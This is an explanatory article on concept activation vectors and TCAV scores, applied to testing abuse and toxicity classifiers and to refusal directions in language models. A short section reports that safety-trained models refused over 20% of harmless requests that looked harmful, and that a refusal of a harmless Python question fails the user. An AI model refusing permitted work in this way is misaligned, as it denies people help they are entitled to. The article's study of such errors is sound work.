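# Concept activation vectors for detecting, steering and attacking safety behavior in language models

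## What a concept activation vector is

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction inside a neural network that represents an idea people would recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or toxicity in a comment. To find a CAV, researchers gather examples of the idea, record the numbers the network computes internally for them, and look for the direction in which these differ from the numbers for other examples. They then use the direction to test whether the network's output depends on the idea, to detect the idea in new inputs, or to steer the network by shifting its internal numbers forwards or backwards along that direction. In language models, all three uses are relevant to safety because the ideas include abuse, harmful requests and the tendency to refuse.

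Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wanted an alternative to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction but don't show what about those pixels mattered. Nejagholi and colleagues later used the method to test classifiers of abusive text, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. Around the same time, other researchers began adding such vectors to a model's activations to change what it wrote.

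### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. In each block, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a further computation transforms the result. The list a block outputs for a token is called an activation. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), an activation typically holds several thousand numbers, and models range from 30 blocks or fewer to 80 or more. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per activation, so it produces 384 activations for a 12-token prompt.

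An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. Each block has its own space, so a direction found at block 10 has no fixed meaning at block 20. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that CAVs for the same concept at different layers have different effects on the output, and they advise computing CAVs at several layers before drawing conclusions about a model.

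Two kinds of language model matter here, text classifiers and generative models. A text classifier sorts texts into classes. Developers often build one by training BERT further on labelled examples, or RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook researchers retrained on more data in 2019. In these models, each token's activation can depend on the tokens before and after it. The model processes the text once and outputs one score per class. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its attention is causal, which means that each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can therefore carry information about the whole prompt, which is one reason researchers often use it.

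For CAVs, the practical difference between a classifier and a generating model is the output. A tester can use a classifier's score for a class, but a generating model has no "toxic" score, so the tester has to choose a substitute, such as the score of a particular next word. Detection and steering don't need an output score because they work directly on the activations. CAVs can be computed from both kinds of network. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, computed them from a BERT-based classifier of film reviews and from SmolLM2, a small generating model, using lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as the concepts.

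### The linear probe and its vector

Suppose an analyst wants a CAV for toxicity at one layer. She collects toxic texts and other texts, runs them all through the network and keeps the activations. Then she fits a linear classifier to them, often by logistic regression. For an activation e, it gives the probability that the text has the concept:

P = sigmoid(w·e + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

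Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in e, and b is a constant. The product w·e is the sum of each weight times its matching number in e. Adding b gives the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the toxic texts get high probabilities and the others get low ones. A linear classifier trained on a model's activations is called a linear probe.

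The activations with a logit of exactly 0 form a flat boundary, and w points straight across it towards the side with the concept. The CAV is w scaled to length 1:

v = w / ||w||

where ||w||, the length of w, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a toy network with two numbers per activation, and let w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation e = (1, 0.5) has a logit of 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and a probability of about 0.95. Moving e by a distance t along v changes the logit by 5t, because w·v = ||w||. A step of −0.6 thus brings this activation to the boundary, where the probability is 0.5.

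The same arithmetic can be used to detect the concept in a new text, by computing the logit of the text's activation. The basic way to steer the model is to add a multiple of v to its activations while it generates. Logistic regression is only one way to get the direction. Kim and colleagues' own code defaults to a linear support vector machine, and the difference between the two groups' average activations often works as well.

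The label on such a vector is not fully reliable. Nicolson and colleagues report that these classifiers are typically 80 to 95% accurate, so the two groups usually overlap somewhat. They also describe entanglement, in which a vector meant for one concept also encodes another. A "striped" vector may represent both striped and red if the two go together in the examples or in the network. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations carry information about the concept. The analyst trains the probe separately from the network, and Lee and colleagues repeat the standard warning that it may have picked up a correlation the network never uses.

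### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' answer was to look at the network's own output. Let h be the part of the network that runs from the chosen layer to the score for one class, say "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for an input x with activation e, is the rate at which h changes when e moves a little along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(e + εv) − h(e)] / ε = ∇h(e)·v

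The gradient ∇h(e) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with v is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes in the direction of the concept. If the gradient at some input is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8) as before, the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards the concept raises the class score. The probe is used only to find v, while h is computed by the network under test and is unrelated to the probe's logit.

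One input shows little about a class, so Kim and colleagues use all the inputs with a given label. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of these inputs with positive sensitivity. For example, five zebra photographs with sensitivities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.2 give a score of 4/5 = 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every input towards the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes almost every input away, and 0.5 indicates no consistent direction. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so it can be 1 even when the effect is tiny. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure of size instead.

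For the zebra test, they trained a probe at each of many layers of an image classifier to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs, then computed the score on zebra images. "Striped" was the most important of the textures. They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy without the captions to estimate roughly how much it depended on the picture. The TCAV scores tracked these estimates closely. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

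### Why random concepts come along

A linear classifier will find a boundary between almost any two sets of examples, including two sets of random photographs, so even a meaningless concept yields a CAV. The score of that CAV can be far from 0.5, which is only the average over many meaningless directions. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a meaningless direction may by chance align with nearly all of them and score 0.9, or point against nearly all of them and score 0.1.

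Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random examples, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test. Others, as Nicolson and colleagues describe, compare the concept's scores with those of random vectors, which shows directly what scores arise by chance. The t-test is useful but fairly easy to pass. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean of 0.53 passes, so a significant result is evidence that an effect is consistent but little evidence of its size.

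The choice of random examples also adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that a practitioner may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, though, because some inputs have a sensitivity close to zero and small changes in the vector flip their sign. For testing, they recommend dividing a fixed number of random examples among several modest runs and averaging the scores. For steering, which needs a stable direction, they recommend using as many examples as possible in a single run.

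### Toxicity, harmfulness and refusal

The concepts in safety research are harder to define than stripes, and three of them are easy to confuse. Toxicity is a property of text. The most influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free Perspective API has scored comments since 2017. Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive other people out of the discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that evidence from social media contradicts this effect on readers, and that the tool doesn't account for who wrote a sentence or to whom. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. After an unannounced retraining, the number of texts that counted as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models,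 fell by 49%. Jigsaw will switch the service off after December 31, 2026, and nobody will then be able to reproduce its scores.

Most work on refusals treats harmfulness as a property of a request: a request is harmful if answering it would help someone do damage. A courteous request for bomb-making instructions is harmful without being toxic. Asking how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) sounds violent but is harmless. Answers can also be harmful, and a request's rating only loosely predicts its answer's rating. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), people rated 1,250 requests separately from the answers GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave. For 89.3% of the harmful requests, the answer was less harmful than the request. Forty answers were more harmful than the request, and 32 of those followed requests that raters had judged safe.

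A model refuses when it declines to answer. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels refusal separately from the harm in an answer, because a model that declines the Python question on the grounds that it cannot help with violence has written harmless text but still failed the user. Refusals are also hard to count. On a test set of tricky cases, a detector that searched for stock phrases reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is best) of 71, while GPT-4 as a judge reached 98. Many steering experiments use one of these two methods to identify refusals.

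Safety training first fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with written refusals, which makes it likely to refuse similar requests. Reinforcement learning commonly follows, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,000 such pairs. The models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but also over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. OpenAI has since moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies an answer's safety by its helpfulness, so a partial, safe answer can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal.

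*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal also have distinct directions inside the model, and that the model sometimes refused a request even though the activations for it fell among those of harmless requests. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so contrasting the two kinds of request is not enough to determine whether the resulting vector represents harmfulness or refusal.

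## Testing whether abuse classifiers respond to explicit and implicit abuse

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, existing classifiers of abusive text had been trained on comments written before the pandemic. Hostile posts about Asian people now contained new words such as "wuhanflu", and many contained no insults or swear words. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked whether these classifiers could still recognise this abuse, and whether concept vectors could explain where they failed.

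They call abuse explicit if it contains profanity, insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing anything about the pandemic, and implicit otherwise. "It is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" is implicit because a reader has to know why the name is hostile.

### Accuracy on old and new abuse

The team trained RoBERTa classifiers on several datasets. Two of them, a set of 43,737 comments from Wikipedia discussions and the Founta set of 62,103 tweets, predate the COVID-19 pandemic. Two more, East-Asian Prejudice (16,000 training tweets) and COVID-HATE (2,319 tweets in total), cover anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic. The team labelled abusive tweets in both pandemic sets by hand and found that 85% of those in COVID-HATE were explicit, compared with 8% of those they checked in East-Asian Prejudice. These two sets share a subject and differ mainly in how openly the writers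 express hostility.

The datasets also differ in vocabulary. Among the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive texts, the Wikipedia comments share 33 with COVID-HATE, about a quarter of them profane or hateful. They share only 15 with East-Asian Prejudice, all ordinary words such as "people" and "need".

The Wikipedia classifier caught 78% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE and 21% of those in East-Asian Prejudice. Its F1 scores, where 1 is best, were 0.69 and 0.27. F1 exaggerates the difference because it depends on how common abuse is in the test set. Abusive tweets make up 43% of COVID-HATE and 19% of the East-Asian Prejudice test set, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would score 0.60 on the first and 0.32 on the second. The AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, gives a fairer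 comparison. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Wikipedia classifier's AUC was 0.74 on COVID-HATE and 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice, a smaller gap.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also trained a classifier on explicit Wikipedia abuse alone, with only 1,294 abusive examples of swearing and insults. Its AUC on COVID-HATE was 0.71, almost as high as the full Wikipedia classifier's, so the many additional comments in the full set helped little in detecting the new explicit abuse. They helped somewhat more on East-Asian Prejudice, where the small classifier's AUC was 0.58.

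### Averaging in place of a trained probe

Labelling a whole test set for explicitness is expensive, so the team adapted the method of Kim and colleagues to build a test that needs only a few examples of each kind of abuse.

1. Choose 100 tweets by hand that express the concept.
2. Run each tweet through the classifier and keep one activation, the 768 numbers that RoBERTa computes for a marker token at the start of the text. The classifier derives its verdict from these numbers.
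3. Draw five of the 100 activations at random and average them. The average is one concept vector: v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Compute each vector's TCAV score for the "abusive" logit, with 2,000 random tweets as inputs. The team reports the mean and standard deviation of the 1,000 scores.

Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to know whether adding the concept to any tweet would make the classifier more likely to label it abusive, so they used random tweets as inputs, whereas Kim and colleagues had used inputs from the class under test. They found that the choice of inputs made little difference.

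The larger change is in the third step. The team first trained a linear probe, as in the original method, but the results varied so much with the choice of random tweets that the team could not reproduce them. Averaging gave steadier scores.

Later measurements support that decision. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a RoBERTa classifier of Wikipedia toxicity, with insults, obscenity and neutral text as concepts and 30 vectors for each. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.162 when the vectors came from a linear support vector machine and 0.000 when they came from the difference of means. A support vector machine's boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it, so a new random sample can tilt it considerably, whereas a mean over all the examples hardly moves. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise found that the difference of means gave the most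 stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

These later vectors use the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of a contrast set, whereas Nejadgholi and colleagues in 2022 only averaged the concept examples.

### Scores for explicit and implicit abuse

The team tested six concepts. Four are kinds of abuse: explicit anti-Asian abuse, implicit abuse from East-Asian Prejudice, implicit abuse from COVID-HATE, and general hate from before the pandemic. The other two, harmless tweets about COVID-19 and random tweets, are controls, and both scored 0.00 for every classifier. The table gives the mean TCAV scores for the four kinds of abuse and each classifier's F1 score on the two pandemic sets. A dash marks a test the team skipped because the classifier was trained on the same texts.

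| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian | Implicit (East-Asian Prejudice) | Implicit (COVID-HATE) | General hate | F1 on COVID-HATE | F1 on East-Asian Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia, explicit only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| COVID-HATE | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 | – | 0.62 |
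| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The scores broadly match the accuracy results. The Wikipedia classifier scores 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse, even though its training data included none about the pandemic, and 0.00 for implicit abuse from East-Asian Prejudice. Only the classifier trained mostly on implicit abuse scores high for both kinds. It also scores 0.00 for harmless COVID-19 tweets, so it does not react to every mention of the virus.

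Other cells in the table fit less well. The COVID-HATE classifier scores only 0.35 for implicit abuse, which Nejadgholi and colleagues do not count as a significant sensitivity. Yet its AUC on East-Asian Prejudice is 0.86, far above the Wikipedia classifier's 0.64. Vocabulary probably accounts for part of this, since the two pandemic sets share half of their most frequent words. The Wikipedia classifier scores 0.32, not zero, for implicit abuse from COVID-HATE, so "implicit abuse" does not behave as a single concept. Five classifiers are enough to show that scores and accuracy tend to go together, but too few to show how well one predicts the other.

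The score of 0.32 has a standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for that mean on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost every vector must therefore have scored near 0 or near 1. About a third of the five-tweet averages raised the "abusive" logit on nearly all 2,000 inputs, and the rest raised it on hardly any. This happens because the chosen activation is close to the output. Aslam and colleagues proved that if the logit is a linear function of the activation, the gradient is the same for every input, so each vector must score exactly 0 or 1. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear step before its output, so this holds only approximately. A few results, such as the explicit-only classifier's 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.12, would be impossible if it held exactly.

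### Why a random concept scores 0 and not 0.5

With the original method, random concepts average a TCAV score of about 0.5, but here the random tweets score 0.00 for all five classifiers. Nejadgholi and colleagues take a zero to mean that the classifier does not associate the concept with abuse. They give three possible reasons: the concept was missing from the training data, it doesn't matter for the label, or the examples have nothing in common.

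The formula suggests a different explanation. It is an inference, and Nejadgholi and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose that the logit is linear in the activation, h(r) = w·r + b, where w is now the classifier's own list of weights. The sensitivity to a vector v is then w·v. If v is the average of five activations, this works out as

w·v = (average logit of the five tweets) − b

The sensitivity is thus the classifier's output on the five examples, shifted by a constant. Most random tweets are harmless, and a working classifier gives them strongly negative logits. Unless b is just as negative, the sensitivity is below zero for every input and the score is 0.

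With a contrast set, the constant disappears. For the difference of means, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) define it in *α-TCAV*, the sensitivity under the same assumption is

w·v = (average logit of the concept examples) − (average logit of the contrast examples)

If both groups are random tweets, this difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and the scores average 0.5.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for implicit abuse. Suppose b is 0 and the average logit is −4 for random tweets, −2 for implicit abuse and 3 for explicit abuse. Without a contrast set, the sensitivities are −4, −2 and 3, so implicit abuse scores 0, the same as random tweets. With random tweets as the contrast set, the sensitivity to implicit abuse is −2 − (−4) = 2, so it scores 1. The classifier in this example responds to implicit abuse, but not strongly enough to label it abusive.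 The same may be true of the real Wikipedia classifier. Its AUC of 0.64 on East-Asian Prejudice means it ranks abusive tweets above harmless ones more often than chance, although the few explicit tweets in that set may account for some of this.

If the explanation is right, the zeros in the table show only that the older classifiers don't flag implicit abuse, not that they are insensitive to it. The match between TCAV scores and accuracy is then less surprising, because a score that nearly repeats the classifier's predictions on 100 tweets should agree with its predictions on a few thousand similar ones. Counting how many of the 100 tweets the classifier flags might be almost as informative. One could test the explanation by subtracting the average activation of ordinary tweets and recomputing the scores.

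The same group kept the averaging method in *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), a study of how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment. The concept made of unrelated examples again scored 0, as did every level of sentiment from very negative to very positive, for the label "sexually explicit". In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), the group went back to a linear classifier with random examples and added a score for the size of the sensitivities.

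### The degree of explicitness

Nejadgholi and colleagues then adapted the test to choose new training data. Updating an old classifier requires labelled examples of the new abuse. Labelling is slow, so developers want to label the texts that will improve the classifier most. The usual method, confidence-based selection, picks the texts that the classifier labels with the least confidence. The team argued that implicit abuse would be more useful, because the classifier already handles explicit abuse, and devised a score for individual texts called the degree of explicitness.

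The score measures how much a new text spoils the concept of explicit abuse. To compute it, take two random examples of explicit abuse and average their activations with that of the new text:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

The method computes the TCAV score of this vector, repeats the process with many other pairs, and averages the scores. If the new text is explicit abuse, the mean stays near 1 because the vector still points towards explicit abuse. Otherwise, the new text shifts the vector away from that direction and the mean falls.

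On abusive tweets from the two pandemic sets, the degree of explicitness had visibly different distributions for explicit and implicit examples, but the classifier's confidence did not distinguish them. The linear approximation explains both results. Under it, a vector has a positive sensitivity when the three texts' logits, each minus b, add up to more than zero. With b = 0, explicit examples with logits of 3 and 2 outweigh a new text with a logit of −4 but not one with −6. The degree of explicitness is then the share of explicit pairs strong enough to outweigh the new text, so it never falls as the classifier's logit for that text rises. A low value means the classifier confidently scores the text as harmless, whereas low confidence means the logit is close to 0, near the boundary. Explicit abuse that the classifier confidently flags and implicit abuse that it confidently misses have equally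 high confidence, but their logits are far apart.

The team's analysis of the East-Asian Prejudice training tweets is consistent with this account. The older classifiers labelled tweets with a low degree of explicitness as harmless and tweets with a high degree as abusive, regardless of whether they were actually abusive.

For the main experiment, the team scored all 16,000 of these tweets with the Wikipedia classifier. They added the 1,000 lowest-scoring tweets and their labels to the Wikipedia training data and retrained the classifier. They repeated this with 2,000 tweets and so on up to 6,000, and did the same with the lowest-confidence tweets. The table shows the best result for each method, along with results for the original classifier and one trained on the Wikipedia data plus all 16,000 tweets.

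| Tweets added to the Wikipedia data | AUC, East-Asian Prejudice | AUC, COVID-HATE | AUC, Wikipedia | F1, East-Asian Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 3,000 with lowest degree of explicitness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 4,000 with lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The 3,000 chosen tweets improved the classifier more than all 16,000 did, with no loss on the original Wikipedia task. With other numbers of chosen tweets, the classifier's F1 score on Wikipedia comments stayed within 2% of the original, while low-confidence tweets lowered it by up to 6%.

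The gain may be overstated, because the team chose the number of tweets that worked best on the East-Asian Prejudice test set, and the AUC of 0.81 comes from that same set. This favours both selection methods, but it can't explain the whole difference between them, because selecting by degree of explicitness did better at every size except 5,000, where the two were about equal. On COVID-HATE, which the team didn't use to choose the number of tweets, selecting by degree of explicitness raised the AUC by 0.04, while selecting low-confidence tweets raised it by 0.01. Even at 0.81, the updated classifier remained well behind one trained on East-Asian Prejudice alone, which reached 0.94 on that test set.

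Selecting tweets by degree of explicitness led to much higher recall (the share of abusive tweets that the classifier catches) than low-confidence selection, but slightly lower precision (the share of flagged tweets that are abusive). Nejadgholi and colleagues attribute the lower precision to a mismatch in the labels. In East-Asian Prejudice, a rude tweet can be labeled negative if its target isn't East Asian, while the Wikipedia data labels rudeness as toxic. The method selects harmless tweets that the old classifier already gets right, so the updated one doesn't learn the narrower definition. They consider the lower precision acceptable where human moderators review flagged posts, since moderators can dismiss false alarms but don't see the posts that the classifier misses.

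### Later work on implicit hate and on language models

*KTCR* (2024) describes a method that changes the training procedure itself instead of the choice of examples. It builds on earlier work with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. There, a student network learns from a teacher network while an extra term in the training objective, the concept loss, makes the student depend less on an irrelevant concept, the colour of the digits. *KTCR* instead uses the concept loss to make a RoBERTa student more sensitive to implicit hate of the kind that appeared after COVID-19. This is more direct than adding data, but it makes the TCAV score less useful as a check. Because training pushes the model towards high sensitivity, a high score afterwards is expected, and only accuracy on new texts can show whether the model has learned to recognise the abuse.

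Classifiers may miss implicit hate partly because of their output layer. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) bypassed the output layer of a BERT classifier trained on explicit hate. They averaged its final activations separately over 500 hateful and 500 harmless texts from a different dataset, then assigned each new text from that dataset to the closer average. On a dataset of posts that imply stereotypes, this raised F1 from 43 to 71 out of 100, and as few as 50 examples per class often did nearly as well. The classifier's activations thus already separated much implicit hate from harmless text, although its output layer did not. The method also improved the results of chatbot moderation models, which were weak on implicit hate. On another implicit dataset, however, the BERT classifier's F1 rose only from 58 to 61 while its accuracy fell, and texts inciting hostility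 remained especially hard to classify. Because the method compares hateful texts with harmless ones, as a contrast set would, its results give some support to the idea that the zero scores reported in 2022 hid a weaker response.

Recent studies have applied concept vectors to larger language models, but few measure sensitivity as Nejadgholi and colleagues did. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) uses CAVs to examine social bias inside language models without requiring hand-written test questions for each kind of bias. The vectors serve only to probe what the model represents, not to change its output. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a study of six instruction-following models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, builds a direction from lists of positive and negative words and projects other concepts onto it. This shows whether the model places a concept nearer the positive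 or the negative words, but not whether its answers depend on that placement.

The full test is easiest to run on a model that produces a single score. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies it to systems that grade language learners' speech. The paper first uses a linear classifier to check whether the activations contain a speaker's gender or first language, then uses the gradient of the grade along the resulting vector to check whether that information affects the grade.

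## Measuring how far a toxicity classifier over-relies on a concept

Classifiers also make the opposite mistake of flagging harmless texts that contain something typical of abuse. Negative emotion is a common trigger. In "I know these people. They are disgusting", the emotion word makes the text abusive. "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" also contains a negative word, but it defends the people it describes. Writing about discrimination requires such words, so a classifier that reacts to them regardless of context will tend to flag texts by the groups that moderation should protect.

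*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* calls this problem false global sufficiency. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept deserves the label. Negative emotion is not sufficient for abuse, so a classifier that labels every text with negative emotion as abusive has learned a false sufficiency. In practice, this is a matter of degree. The term "spurious correlation" usually refers to an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, whereas negative emotion is relevant evidence of abuse. The difficulty is finding out whether a classifier gives it too much weight.

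### A baseline from a challenge set

The direct way to find out is to collect abusive and harmless texts that all contain the concept, in equal numbers, and see whether the classifier can tell them apart. The team calls this a challenge set. Because moderators choose different thresholds (the probability above which a text counts as abusive), the team computes the accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1, takes the area under that curve and subtracts it from 1:

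false sufficiency = 1 − area under the accuracy-threshold curve

For a balanced set, this reduces to something simpler. At a threshold t, accuracy is half the share of abusive texts scored above t plus half the share of harmless texts scored at or below t. Averaged over all thresholds, the first share equals the mean probability that the classifier gives to the abusive texts, m₁. The second equals 1 minus the mean for the harmless ones, m₀. Therefore

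false sufficiency = (1 − (m₁ − m₀)) / 2

A perfect classifier, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, scores 0. A classifier that gives both groups the same average probability scores 0.5. This is the practical maximum, because a classifier would score higher only if it gave harmless texts a higher average probability than abusive ones.

A classifier that gave every text in the set a probability of 0.01 would score 0.5 too, even though it ignores the concept. The measure therefore indicates over-reliance only if the classifier also flags most of the harmless texts.

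For the first challenge set, the team took 280 sentences from HateCheck, a published collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. Half are hateful descriptions, such as "All immigrants like them are vile". The other half denounce hate and quote it, as in "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting". The team tested three public classifiers based on RoBERTa, each named after its training data:

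- Civil Comments, trained on 1.8 million comments from news websites with an extra training objective meant to reduce bias against identity groups.
- Jigsaw, trained on the same news comments plus 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions.
- TweetEval, built on a model that had processed 58 million tweets, then trained on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensiveness.

All three classifiers labeled most sentences of both kinds as abusive over a wide range of thresholds. Their false sufficiency scores were 0.41 for Civil Comments, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval. By the formula above, the average probability of abuse was only 0.18 and 0.20 higher for hateful sentences than for denunciations in the first two classifiers, and no higher in TweetEval.

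### Direction and magnitude

Writing and labelling a challenge set for every concept takes work, so the team looked for a measure that needs only a list of words. They kept the TCAV score, the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity, under the name of direction score, and added a magnitude score. For a set X of inputs, with S(x) the sensitivity of the abuse logit to the concept at input x:

magnitude = (sum of S(x) over the inputs with S(x) > 0) / |X|

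Inputs with negative sensitivities add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator. The table shows two invented classifiers tested on the same five inputs.

| Input | Sensitivity, classifier A | Sensitivity, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Direction | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Magnitude | 0.10/5 = 0.02 | 1.00/5 = 0.20 |

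In both classifiers, a small step towards the concept raises the abuse logit on four of the five inputs, but the same step raises it ten times as much in B. The team suggests that a large effect can override the context.

Magnitudes from different classifiers are not strictly comparable. Doubling every number in a classifier's activation and halving the weights applied to it would leave its predictions unchanged but halve its sensitivity to a vector of length 1. Dropping the negative values also gives pure noise a magnitude above zero. Both problems make it necessary to compute the same scores for random concepts in each classifier.

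### The comparison of three classifiers

The team built the concept from sentences that pair one of seven protected groups with one of several hundred words for disgust and anger, such as "women are" followed by the word. They trained each vector to separate 50 of these sentences from 200 random tweets, and measured sensitivity on 2,000 other tweets. The random concepts were sets of random tweets. Standard deviations are in brackets.

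| Score | Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Direction, concept | 0.67 (0.05) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Direction, random | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) |
| Magnitude, concept | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Magnitude, random | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.01) |

The direction score is 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so it cannot distinguish them. The magnitude score can, and it singles out TweetEval, which also did worst on the challenge set. Civil Comments has about the same magnitude as Jigsaw, which agrees with the challenge set. But unlike Jigsaw's, its magnitude is significantly above the baseline from random concepts, so by this test Civil Comments over-relies on negative emotion and Jigsaw does not. The challenge set barely shows this difference.

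The team repeated the comparison with four separate emotions and groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected, such as doctors and football players. For each emotion they wrote five abusive and five harmless sentence patterns, which gave 40 sentences of each kind. For example, "All teachers are abhorrent" is abusive and "teachers were infuriated by the injustice" is harmless.

| Classifier | Measure | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
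|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | False sufficiency | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Civil Comments | Magnitude | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | False sufficiency | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Jigsaw | Magnitude | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | False sufficiency | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TweetEval | Magnitude | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

TweetEval comes out worst on both measures for every emotion, and the team concludes that the magnitude score gives similar results without a challenge set. The two measures agree on which of these three classifiers is worst, but on little else in the table. For all four emotions, Jigsaw has lower false sufficiency than Civil Comments but higher magnitude. Within each of these two classifiers, disgust has the highest magnitude and the lowest false sufficiency. On anger, Civil Comments does almost as badly as TweetEval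 on the challenge set, but its magnitude is about an eighth of TweetEval's.

One reason may be that classifiers are often right to treat disgust as a strong sign of toxicity, since a text that calls a group disgusting usually is abusive. A classifier can give the word a lot of weight and still recognise the exceptions, but the magnitude score measures only the weight.

### Positive and negative sentiment

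The team had already tested the Civil Comments classifier in *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), using vectors averaged from concept examples alone. The classifier separately scores general toxicity and subtypes such as insult and identity attack. The concepts were five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The team represented each level with 100 adjectives, each placed in the sentence "They are [adjective]."

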